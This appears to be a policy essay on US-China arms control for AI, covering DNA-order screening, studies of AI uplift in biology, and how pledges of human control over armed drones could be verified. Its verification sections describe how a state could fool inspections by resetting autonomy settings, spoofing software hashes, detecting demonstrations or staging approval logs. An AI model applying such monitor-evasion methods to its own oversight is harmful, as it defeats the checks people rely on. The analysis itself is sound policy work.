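American measures so far deal more with biological research than with AI. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern. Gain-of-function research changes what a pathogen can do, for example by making it spread more easily. The order also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy.

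The same order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the federal framework for DNA-synthesis screening, but the office missed the deadline. The framework requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen their orders. It does not require every supplier to screen, so a customer with private money can buy from one that doesn't.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an enforced requirement that all institutions with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that government testers evaluate advanced models for biological risks. Trump opposes broad regulation of AI but has not objected to controls on DNA orders.

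California has gone further on the models themselves. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large developers to explain their safeguards and publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. The law doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for medium- or high-risk biotechnology research. It also bars individuals from buying or holding equipment and biological agents on a control list. On paper, the law is stricter than the American approach because it applies whether or not a buyer receives government funding. It gives suppliers much less guidance on what to do when a respectable institution orders an unfamiliar genetic sequence.

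Beijing has addressed AI's part in this through guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. Version 2.0, published a year later, lists loss of control over knowledge of these weapons as a separate risk and warns that extremists could use AI to acquire it. The framework is not a law, so a company that ignores it does not automatically face a penalty. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks, but biology is left to other rules.

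Both governments have therefore recognised much the same danger in their own documents, so officials have something to compare in the dialogue. Each could explain how it screens DNA orders without revealing anything about its weapons or its most advanced models.

Companies have set more specific limits than either government. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

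These thresholds trigger safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the weights, after which the company may still release the model. The thresholds depend on the company's own judgment, and the company can rewrite them. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a comparable framework in July 2025 that includes biological and chemical risks. Such detailed thresholds appear to be rarer among Chinese companies. If the November plan to exchange testing methods goes ahead, comparing these thresholds would be a sensible place to start.

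### Evidence on uplift

How much these limits matter depends on whether AI helps people make weapons. The best experiment on beginners found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

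Those percentages represent four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have done better than the other group, so the result cannot show that AI made no difference. It does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large advantage. Most participants failed even with AI, probably because laboratory work requires practical skill as well as information.

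There were some signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and on one of them 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62, which would mean AI more than doubled it. Newer models may help more, but a trial on this scale takes months, and companies release models faster than that.

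Developers' tests suggest that people who already have skills and money pose a greater danger. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders find such judgments hard to check because publishing the full tests could be dangerous. Anthropic also has conflicting incentives, since a frightening result advertises the model's power but makes the model harder to release.

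There is firmer public evidence that AI can design working viruses. In September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, posted a paper describing 16 working viruses from roughly 300 AI designs. The viruses attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, and doctors might eventually use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, wrote that American researchers first designed working viruses with AI in August 2026, but the paper had already appeared by then.

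These results show that an AI model can write a complete set of viral genes that functions in a real cell. They do not show that AI can design a virus that could cause a human pandemic. The team started from one of the simplest and best-studied viruses, had expert laboratory staff, and used models whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the main training data. The work also shows that a careless ban could block useful research, because a rule against designing viruses with AI would have stopped this work on a possible treatment.

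The evidence of uplift from AI is stronger for skilled teams than for novices. This is a problem for an agreement aimed at non-state actors, because the people AI helps most may work for governments or well-funded laboratories. A rule against unauthorised access would not stop a state from using its own models.

### Lewis's case against a treaty

Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, does not think a formal agreement is realistic now. He thinks governments would first have to see the same danger, agree that it needs action and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a common fear, and they had also lived through the Second World War, but AI has produced nothing comparable. He argues that China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development.

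He considers the UN too large for a first negotiation. Talks between Washington and Beijing alone would be simpler, but Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to join, and each new participant would make agreement harder. He also doesn't want companies to negotiate as equals with governments, but governments still need to consult them because companies run the models and make most of the synthetic DNA.

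Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow American progress. He writes that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, Beijing proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. In AI, a limit on the most capable models would probably restrict American companies first, while a limit on publishing model weights would affect Chinese companies more. Each government could present the limit that mainly affects its rival as a neutral safety rule.

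Lewis's other main objection is dual use. Equipment for brewing beer can also grow biological agents, and earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries. Governments can also misread what they see from a distance. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan based on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the factory as a suspected biological weapons plant, but Washington had alleged that it made an ingredient for nerve gas. In either case, the evidence was far too weak to justify an attack.

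He adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. AI can improve a weapon's design without solving this problem. The argument is somewhat convincing for governments, which have populations to protect, but less so for a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive.

Lewis overstates how rarely people have used biological weapons. He mentions only an attack on salad bars and one on a subway. The first was a biological attack in 1984, when a religious group in Oregon poisoned more than 700 people with salmonella. But if the second is the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, the weapon was sarin, a chemical agent. He leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 and Japan's use of plague and other diseases against China during the Second World War, which gives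 China its own historical reason to take the subject seriously.

### The argument from shared interest

*The Pilot*, from the Honolulu-based institute Pacific Forum, makes the more hopeful argument that the risks of openly available AI models for biology "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all", which could force governments to cooperate. A contagious virus made by a terrorist group could reach both Shanghai and Los Angeles within days, whichever country's model had helped to design it, so neither government would gain an advantage over the other by letting this happen.

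Biology is a better subject for talks than most of military AI because each country has a reason to act even if the other does not. If both countries slow down their drones to allow human approval, each has to worry that the other will cheat and win a battle. If China screens DNA orders and the United States does not, China is still somewhat safer. It gains more if the United States also screens, because a buyer seeking dangerous DNA then has fewer suppliers that will fill the order without checking it.

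The same reasoning applies to only some of the four possible bans. A company that gives up a powerful biological model may lose a valuable medicine to a foreign competitor, and a government may worry that its rival has secretly kept one to develop weapons. Shared fear of terrorists doesn't remove either concern. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest for order screening, fairly good for access controls, and weak for a general limit on what models can do.

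Lewis wrote on 31 August that China appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Less than four weeks later, the two governments announced their dialogue. That claim is now less convincing than his objections about dual use and verification, though the governments may still not discuss biology in any depth.

He also asks what governments would need to add to existing agreements such as the BWC, which leaves room for something short of a new treaty. Even that would be difficult because, according to Pacific Forum, the convention has very little money and governments have gone unpunished for past violations. Any addition that relied on the convention's own staff would need more funding to do much.

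Washington and Beijing could avoid much of that difficulty if each required its own DNA suppliers to screen orders and check customers. They would not need to agree on which AI models were dangerous, and neither would have to give up lawful research. The United States would first have to extend its rules to buyers without federal funding, and China would have to tell its suppliers more precisely what to look for.

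## Why a human-control pledge is hard to verify

Most arms agreements limit things inspectors can count. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers in 1972, each checked the other mainly by photographing silos from space. A pledge of human control concerns how a weapon behaves, which satellites can't photograph. War on the Rocks noted that the AI understandings of September 2026 included no means of verification, and Bessent's published remarks on Shenzhen don't describe any.

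### Two identical drones

An inspector examining two armed drones may find no visible difference between one that cannot fire until an officer approves the strike and one that picks its own targets. Both may carry a camera, a computer, a radio and a missile. A remotely operated drone also needs a capable computer, for example to steer itself when the radio fails, and an autonomous drone usually keeps a radio. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely.

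An inspector could ask to read a drone's software. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, described the usual objections that no country would allow this and that even well-documented code is hard to interpret. The owner might also disguise the code. If the drone recognises targets with a neural network, its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that were learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what such numbers do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) judges that their methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

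The paper contrasts this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which inspectors used a detector to identify a missile's type from the neutrons it gave off. Trained people from either side could check the reading against an agreed standard, but nobody has a comparable detector for autonomy.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) observed in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check than a human-control pledge, because inspectors would only have to look for weapons on a vehicle with no room for people. But Altmann (2024) wrote in *Verification Is Possible* that around 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024, and he did not expect them to give these up soon. Neither Trump nor Xi has suggested such a ban.

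### The odds of catching a violator

Inspectors would not need to examine every drone. Suppose a country declares 200 of them and secretly sets 20 to attack without approval. Inspectors choose 20 of the 200 at random, and they always recognise the forbidden setting when they see it. The chance that they find at least one violator is

P = 1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all 20 inspected drones come from the 180 that comply. It equals 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181, or about 0.109, so P is about 0.89. By examining a tenth of the drones, the inspectors have an 89 percent chance of catching the country. Examining 27 drones would raise that to 95 percent.

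Inspectors have an 89 percent chance of catching the country only because it altered 20 drones. If it had altered just two, inspecting 20 drones would catch it 19 percent of the time. Even with 20 altered drones, the chance would drop to about 65 percent if inspectors recognised the forbidden setting only half the time.

All these figures assume that the setting doesn't change during the visit. If the owner learns that inspectors are coming, a single command might reset all 20 noncompliant drones in minutes. The inspectors would then have no chance of finding a violation, even if they examined all 200 drones. Once they had left, the owner could switch the setting back. For this reason, Mittelsteadt (2021) warned in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that an inspection gives certainty only "in the very short term".

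Surprise visits help if resetting is slow. Suppose technicians had to connect a cable to each drone and had reset 18 of the 20 when the inspectors arrived. Two drones would still violate the pledge, so the chance of detection would be back at 19 percent. A treaty could therefore require that the change involve replacing a physical part, though armed forces that want to update their drones quickly would dislike this.

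The calculation also assumes that the country declared all its drones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how international nuclear safeguards, which at first concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Before any of the weapons programmes behind those facilities produced a bomb, either other evidence exposed the programme or the government abandoned it. Drones stored in a shed are much easier to hide than a uranium plant.

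Timing may be the most serious problem. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, who said that verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A secret missile factory takes years to change the military balance, so there is time to respond. But a government could keep its drones under human control throughout peacetime, pass every inspection, and remove that control when a war began, leaving its opponent little time to respond.

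### Transparency and military secrets

More intrusive inspections would solve some of these problems, but governments have reasons to refuse them even when they have no plans to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of the difficulty. In it, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Let τ be the probability that the monitor detects cheating. The deal has to meet two requirements:

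- **Transparency.** τ must be at least some minimum, τmin. A state tempted to cheat weighs what it would gain by arming, minus the cost, against the benefits it would lose if the other side found out. The larger and quicker the gain, the higher τmin has to be.
- **Security.** τ must be no more than some maximum, τmax. The openness that exposes cheating also exposes weaknesses. Beyond a certain point, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it had learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than to keep the deal.

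A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the least transparency needed to deter cheating (τmin) is no greater than the most the inspected state can safely allow (τmax). If deterring cheating requires a 70 percent chance of detection, but any arrangement with more than a 40 percent chance gives away too much, no level of inspection works for both sides. Coe and Vaynman found that without this security problem, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely let inspectors look anywhere.

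Their historical cases include the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

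In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The final treaty let each side monitor a missile plant with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off exists but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome, because officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can say that inspections would be too dangerous or too weak. Altmann notes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext.

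Targeting software seems likely to fail both requirements. It raises τmin because changing a setting takes little time or money, could give a big advantage in battle, and requires no construction that a spy could notice. It also lowers τmax because the code that shows whether a person must approve a strike may sit beside the code that identifies targets. An inspector who learned that a drone ignored any vehicle without a certain heat pattern could tell her own army how to disguise its missile launchers.

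Nuclear command systems are even more sensitive. To confirm that no software can order a launch, an inspector would have to trace the routes a launch order travels, and her country would then know which links to cut. The Lima pledge is therefore probably the hardest of the two countries' promises to verify, although it is also the one they have least reason to break.

Bessent said in September that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Negotiators would have to find something like the INF sensor. According to another article in War on the Rocks, solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Better analytical software would help inspectors spot cheating, but it would also help them infer secrets from the same data. If governments then restricted the data, opponents at home could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand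 more access.

### Exercises and demonstrations

Observing military exercises would be the most familiar method. Altmann recommends it, along with visits to bases, and European governments have long experience of both under the Vienna Document. An observer could count the operators. If a brigade attacked with 400 drones and had 12 people at consoles, those people could hardly be choosing every target. The observer might also see whether crews practised refusing a strike. However, the host would reveal its tactics and how quickly its units deploy. It would also control what the observer saw, and could use a full team of operators in the exercise but fight without them in a war.

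A demonstration is a narrower test, in which the owner flies a drone that finds a target, requests approval and holds its fire when none comes. The inspector could make cheating harder by picking the drone herself and jamming its radio. If the drone fires, she has found a violation, but if it waits, she has learned only that it can wait. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, and a drone's software could similarly detect a demonstration.

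Tests that the owner would rather hide might reveal more. Gubrud and Altmann argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive trials while operating autonomously, and that a state would struggle to conceal a large programme. Satellites and radio receivers could monitor the test ranges. The argument is less convincing now than it was in 2013, because engineers can do more of the work in simulation and simple autonomous weapons take little skill to make. Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built paintball guns that aim and fire by themselves. The argument may still hold for large swarms and expensive aircraft.

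### Inspecting the path to the trigger

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to inspect only the subsystem that releases a drone's weapons. A drone has other subsystems for navigation, sensors, fuel and communications. The owner would keep most of these closed, and inspectors would assume that the closed ones contained AI. Engineers would install a checkpoint where instructions enter the weapons-release subsystem. This short program would accept instructions only from approved sources.

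Suppose a drone's navigation software sends the coordinates of a vehicle. A short checkpoint program could let them through but block any command to fire that didn't come from the operator's console. The inspector reads this program and traces each input to its source. If a command to fire could come from a closed subsystem, the drone fails the inspection.

This would show that on the day of the visit no hidden software could launch the missile by itself. The inspector would need to know only what the neural network is connected to, which avoids the hopeless task of interpreting the network itself. The owner would reveal much less than in a full inspection, although details of the weapons-release system could still help a hacker.

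Existing drones were not built for it, though, and Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many have subsystems too closely connected to separate in this way. He expects the necessary changes to come gradually, as armed forces design new weapons. The checkpoint also doesn't verify how the operator reaches her decision, so a drone would pass even if software chose every target and she pressed "fire" each time.

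Inspectors could do a quicker check by looking for specialised AI chips near the weapons controls. Mittelsteadt suggests this only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially on small drones. Kallenborn treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That seems overconfident for cheap drones, which may need only simple software to recognise a tank.

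### Fingerprints of software

Inspectors can use cryptography to detect changes made to software after an inspection. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash. An inspector who has approved a drone's software can therefore keep its hash, without taking a copy of the code, and compare it with a new hash a year later.

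Mittelsteadt estimates that defeating the best hash functions could take decades, but a cheat would have easier options. He could give the inspector's device a clean copy of the software while the drone ran a different one, so the inspector would need trustworthy hardware that measured the program actually in use. He could also change a separate settings file without touching the program, and the hash would still match if it covered only the program.

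Including the settings in the hash would create a different problem, because armed forces legitimately change some of them before every mission. Software updates also change the hash, so weekly updates to keep up with the enemy would give each type of drone 52 new hashes a year. A new hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmless, so an inspector would have to check again each time.

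Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that measures the faint electromagnetic signals a computer emits as it runs. The sensor would record the usual pattern and report any departure from it. He cites research in which a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time, but wear, power lines and radar jamming could alter the signals. An air force would also have to attach a foreign monitoring device to a combat drone, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China agreeing to that.

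The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says it is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI, but it doubts that tools developed by industry will protect secrets as well as governments demand in arms control. A leak could lead an air force to lose a war, which is a greater harm than the financial loss a company risks.

### Sealed records of human approval

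Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving in advance that a weapon could not attack by itself. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack, and Altmann developed the idea in 2024. It would work as follows:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the drone to fire. Her console records what she saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and codes identifying her and her commander.
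2. The console calculates a hash of this record. A "glass box", whose design both sides know, stores the hash with the exact time.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone. That box also records when the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, but the full records stay with the country that made them.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose some attacks, either at random or because they are suspicious, and ask for the full records. They calculate the hashes again. If these match, nobody has altered the records since the attack.

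The order could have caused the launch only if the console recorded it before the missile left, for example at 14:03:10 for a launch at 14:03:12. The hash stored on the drone also shows that the drone was in contact with that console. The country can't replace an embarrassing video with a better one, because the inspectors already hold the hash of the original.

The method reveals little during the fighting, since anyone who stole the hashes would have only meaningless characters. Altmann expects it to be cheap, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. Handing over the full record reveals more, including how sharp the cameras are, how operators work and perhaps how a unit fights. A delay of some months makes the tactics less sensitive, but details of the cameras could stay sensitive for much longer, since a camera may remain in service for twenty years.

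A country could cheat by attacking with a drone that has no glass box. It could also rig the console so that software enters the approval, then add a staged video of someone's hands. If a drone loses contact and attacks anyway, its box may be lost at sea. Altmann suggests that drones that destroy themselves in an attack should send their data to the console first, but this requires a working link. He also writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, so his claim that the method can check compliance with an "adequate degree of certainty" is premature.

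Someone also has to hold the hashes. Altmann prefers an international organisation, but says a trusted intermediary could hold them before any treaty exists. Coe and Vaynman are more wary of third parties, because a state may suspect a third party of bias or fear that its enemy has infiltrated it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq, and Beijing would remember this if Washington proposed a similar body.

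These records concern single attacks, while the narrow version of Bessent's pledge concerns the launch of a "major military operation". The useful record of a launch might be a commander's signed order. A government could deposit a hash of the order immediately and reveal the order itself after the war. An isolated deposit would warn the enemy that something was about to happen, but the government could avoid this by depositing a code every hour, whether or not it had issued an order.

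### Evidence after an incident

Investigating a suspicious attack may not require the attacker's cooperation, because the other side can recover drones that crash. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and expected heavy losses. A captured drone may contain flight logs and images. If it can't receive commands during flight, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously, though it could also have followed a preprogrammed route.

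The way a drone attacks can also provide clues. If 200 drones hit 200 separate moving targets within a minute, and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each target, one operator can check only six in that time, so the attacker would need at least 34 operators to check them all. A force with only five consoles would have to explain how it did so. It might answer that an officer had approved the whole group, which the pledge, as Bessent described it, does not forbid.

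Investigators will often find nothing conclusive. Armed forces can encrypt a drone's data or make the drone destroy itself. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. Three years later, Altmann said only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

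The United States or China could use the AI incident channel they agreed on in September to request records after, say, a drone sank a coastguard boat, though neither government has said the channel would work this way. The country that owned the drone would then have to choose between releasing sensitive video and letting the other side assume the worst.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Secret intelligence could provide the clearest proof of a breach. An intercepted order to switch a squadron to automatic attack would be better evidence than any amount of drone wreckage. Kallenborn adds that training, doctrine and public policy provide context, because an army that plans to rely on autonomous weapons has to prepare its people for them. Gubrud and Altmann would legally require soldiers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them.

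Inspectors in Iraq missed most of the biological weapons programme and parts of the nuclear one until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. An agreement can't depend on that kind of luck. Iraq had hidden its programmes so well that in 2002 American intelligence agencies, lacking hard evidence, wrongly assumed it was still pursuing these weapons.

A government may also have evidence it can't safely make public. If Washington quoted a Chinese order publicly, Beijing would look for the source and close it off, so Washington might stay silent so it could keep listening.

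China would find this kind of monitoring easier than the United States would. The Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, auditors report on its AI projects, and journalists obtain its internal memos. American analysts have far less to read about the People's Liberation Army, and a Chinese officer who reported a violation would take an enormous personal risk. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States tended to favour inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. This difference in openness now gives Washington a reason to ask for inspections and Beijing a reason to refuse.

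### What a perfect log leaves out

Suppose every drone had a glass box, nobody could fake a record, and inspectors saw every attack. If an officer looked at a screen for six seconds and pressed a button, the inspectors would know that she pressed it, but not whether she judged the target or simply trusted the software, as people with an automated adviser often do.

Gubrud and Altmann saw part of this problem. They admitted that it is difficult to prove even that a particular person gave a command, and proposed physical keys to tie each console to an accountable operator. They also criticised the Pentagon's definition of selecting a target because it does not specify what the operator must do. Under that definition, she might mark a target with a cursor or, if the screen showed only one, just say "Go". Their own, much stricter standard requires a commander to have enough information to tell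 combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire.

A log could help to check part of that standard by recording whether she opened the original pictures, for how long, and how often she refused. An officer who approved 300 strikes at four seconds each and never refused one was probably not judging them, whereas 90 seconds on each and 20 refusals would suggest that she was. But if inspectors used a minimum time as their test, commanders could order everyone to wait 30 seconds before pressing the button.

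A better test would be to add a few false targets to training exercises and count how many an operator approves. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If operators approved 45 of 50 false targets, their approval would be little evidence of human control. Both armed forces could test their own crews this way, but sharing the results with a rival would be much harder because the rival would learn exactly which decoys worked.

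*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) finds two ideas of control in the Pentagon's directive, control by design and a "finger on the button". The second covers the rule that an attack must stay within its commander's intended timeframe. Logs are reasonably good evidence that a weapon kept to that timeframe. To judge the weapon's design, an inspector would need design documents and test results, which reveal even more about the weapon than logs do.

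A log could expose the most blatant violation, an attack that no person ordered, and make some sham approvals look suspicious. That might be enough to verify a pledge that requires only that a human be "involved". But if the pledge requires meaningful human control, much of the relevant evidence is in the operator's mind, which a log doesn't record.

### Rules that nobody can check

States do keep some rules without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons that leave fragments X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers, none of which has compliance measures. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, add the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which require governments to report their stockpiles but not to admit inspectors. They also found that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on whether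 it succeeds, which is encouraging for a pledge that exists only in an interview.

These examples offer limited guidance for a human-control pledge. Armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, whereas autonomous drones could be very useful to them. Breaches of the older rules also tend to leave evidence. A surgeon can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, but injuries from a drone's missile don't show whether an officer approved the strike.

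This matters because states keep such rules in large part out of fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The threat of retaliation can deter a violation only if the other side would notice it. A mistake can also set off retaliation that destroys the rule. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the two countries' restraint over bombing cities collapsed. If Chinese commanders wrongly concluded that American drones were attacking without human approval, they might let their own drones do the same, and the Americans would have no quick way to prove them wrong.

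There is still a good case for an unverified rule, mostly because of what it does inside each country. Officers can cite it when drafting orders or refusing to buy a weapon, and lawyers can cite it when reviewing weapons. Lamberth and Scharre note that institutions in democracies can make a government somewhat more likely to keep following a rule even after an enemy has broken it. It is harder to say how far this would apply in China, where the party could change the policy without public debate.

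Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, stress that a rule needs a clear line between what it permits and what it forbids. "No major military operation without a human being involved" lacks the clarity of "no gas", which soldiers could understand. A clearer rule could be worth having even without verification if obeying it put a country at little disadvantage. A promise that a person will order any nuclear strike meets that condition. So does a promise that a person will approve the targets of a planned attack, because staff usually have time to check them. A promise to keep a person in the loop when missiles are seconds away doesn't meet it, because a navy that kept the promise might lose ships to one that cheated.

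The two governments could also choose rules whose violation would be visible from outside. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on a weapon's size, weight or payload, or on how it behaves. For example, a rule could require armed drones to stay 20 km away from the other country's crewed ships. A ship's radar could show whether a drone had come too close, though not who was controlling it.

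## Verifying limits on AI in biology and chemistry

International inspectors have checked compliance with the ban on chemical weapons since 1997, but nobody inspects for biological ones. If a US-China agreement just banned using AI to make these weapons, existing inspections would help verify only the chemical half. If it also limited the AI models themselves, the two governments would need new verification methods, most of which have been proposed but not put into use.

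### How inspectors count chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munitions, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical agents that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

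Inspectors also check that the chemical industry is not making new weapons. The treaty lists the most relevant chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold a total of no more than one tonne of them. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make some inks and mustard gas. A government must declare any plant that handles more than one tonne of it a year, and inspectors can visit plants that handle more than ten. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. Inspectors can make routine visits to plants that produce more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year.

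Suppose inspectors give an ink factory 48 hours' notice that they will check its thiodiglycol. They compare the equipment with the factory's declaration, perhaps take samples, and go through the accounts. The factory began the year with 10 tonnes, bought 60 and used 55, so it should have 15 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 12, three tonnes are missing. Measurement errors might explain half a tonne, but the managers will have to account for the rest, for example with a sales record or a spill report.

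This kind of material accounting works because a plant can't turn one tonne of ingredients into ten tonnes of poison, and an army would need tonnes of most chemical agents to affect a battle. It gives little protection against a terrorist group that needs only a few kilograms.

If a government used AI to design a nerve agent, it would still need ingredients, a plant and people to run it. Inspectors could therefore look for much the same evidence as they did before AI, and they would not have to prove that anyone had used it.

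AI makes the CWC's lists of chemicals less useful. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, CWC members took 20 months to agree to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. Software can propose new toxic molecules much faster. The treaty bans unlisted toxic chemicals as weapons too, but routine inspections mainly follow the lists and a plant's declared output, so they could miss a new agent made from common ingredients.

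### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC has a stronger tool for suspicious sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, even at an undeclared site. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host may cover secret equipment and limit which rooms inspectors enter, and it has up to 108 hours after they land to let them into the site.

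No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is probably that governments fear the embarrassment of being wrong. In 1993, before the treaty took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched its cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none, and China still resented the episode years later. A government also has to expect the country it accuses to demand an inspection in return.

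The United States has also weakened challenge inspections. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, although the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow this. If Washington asked China to open a laboratory under a new agreement on AI, Beijing could cite that law to justify refusing.

### Organisms that grow

Counting works much less well in biology. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes, 20 divisions multiply the original amount by 2²⁰, or about one million, so one milligram becomes about one kilogram in 10 hours. Real cultures slow down as they run out of food and space, but a laboratory could lose a milligram without anyone noticing, and that milligram could still grow to replace the entire stock.

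An inspection that finds no pathogen does not prove compliance, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a hidden vial after they leave. The 108 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) allows a host country before it must give inspectors access would be long enough to sterilise a fermenter, whereas traces of a nerve agent can stay in a plant's pipes and soil for much longer.

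Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a laboratory is for. They could ask why a vaccine institute needs equipment for turning bacteria into a fine powder, or why its staff never publish. Such evidence can be persuasive, but it doesn't give inspectors a figure like the ink factory's missing three tonnes. Toxins such as ricin fall between chemicals and pathogens. They come from living things but don't reproduce, so inspectors can measure how much there is. Both conventions ban them as weapons.

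### The protocol of 2001

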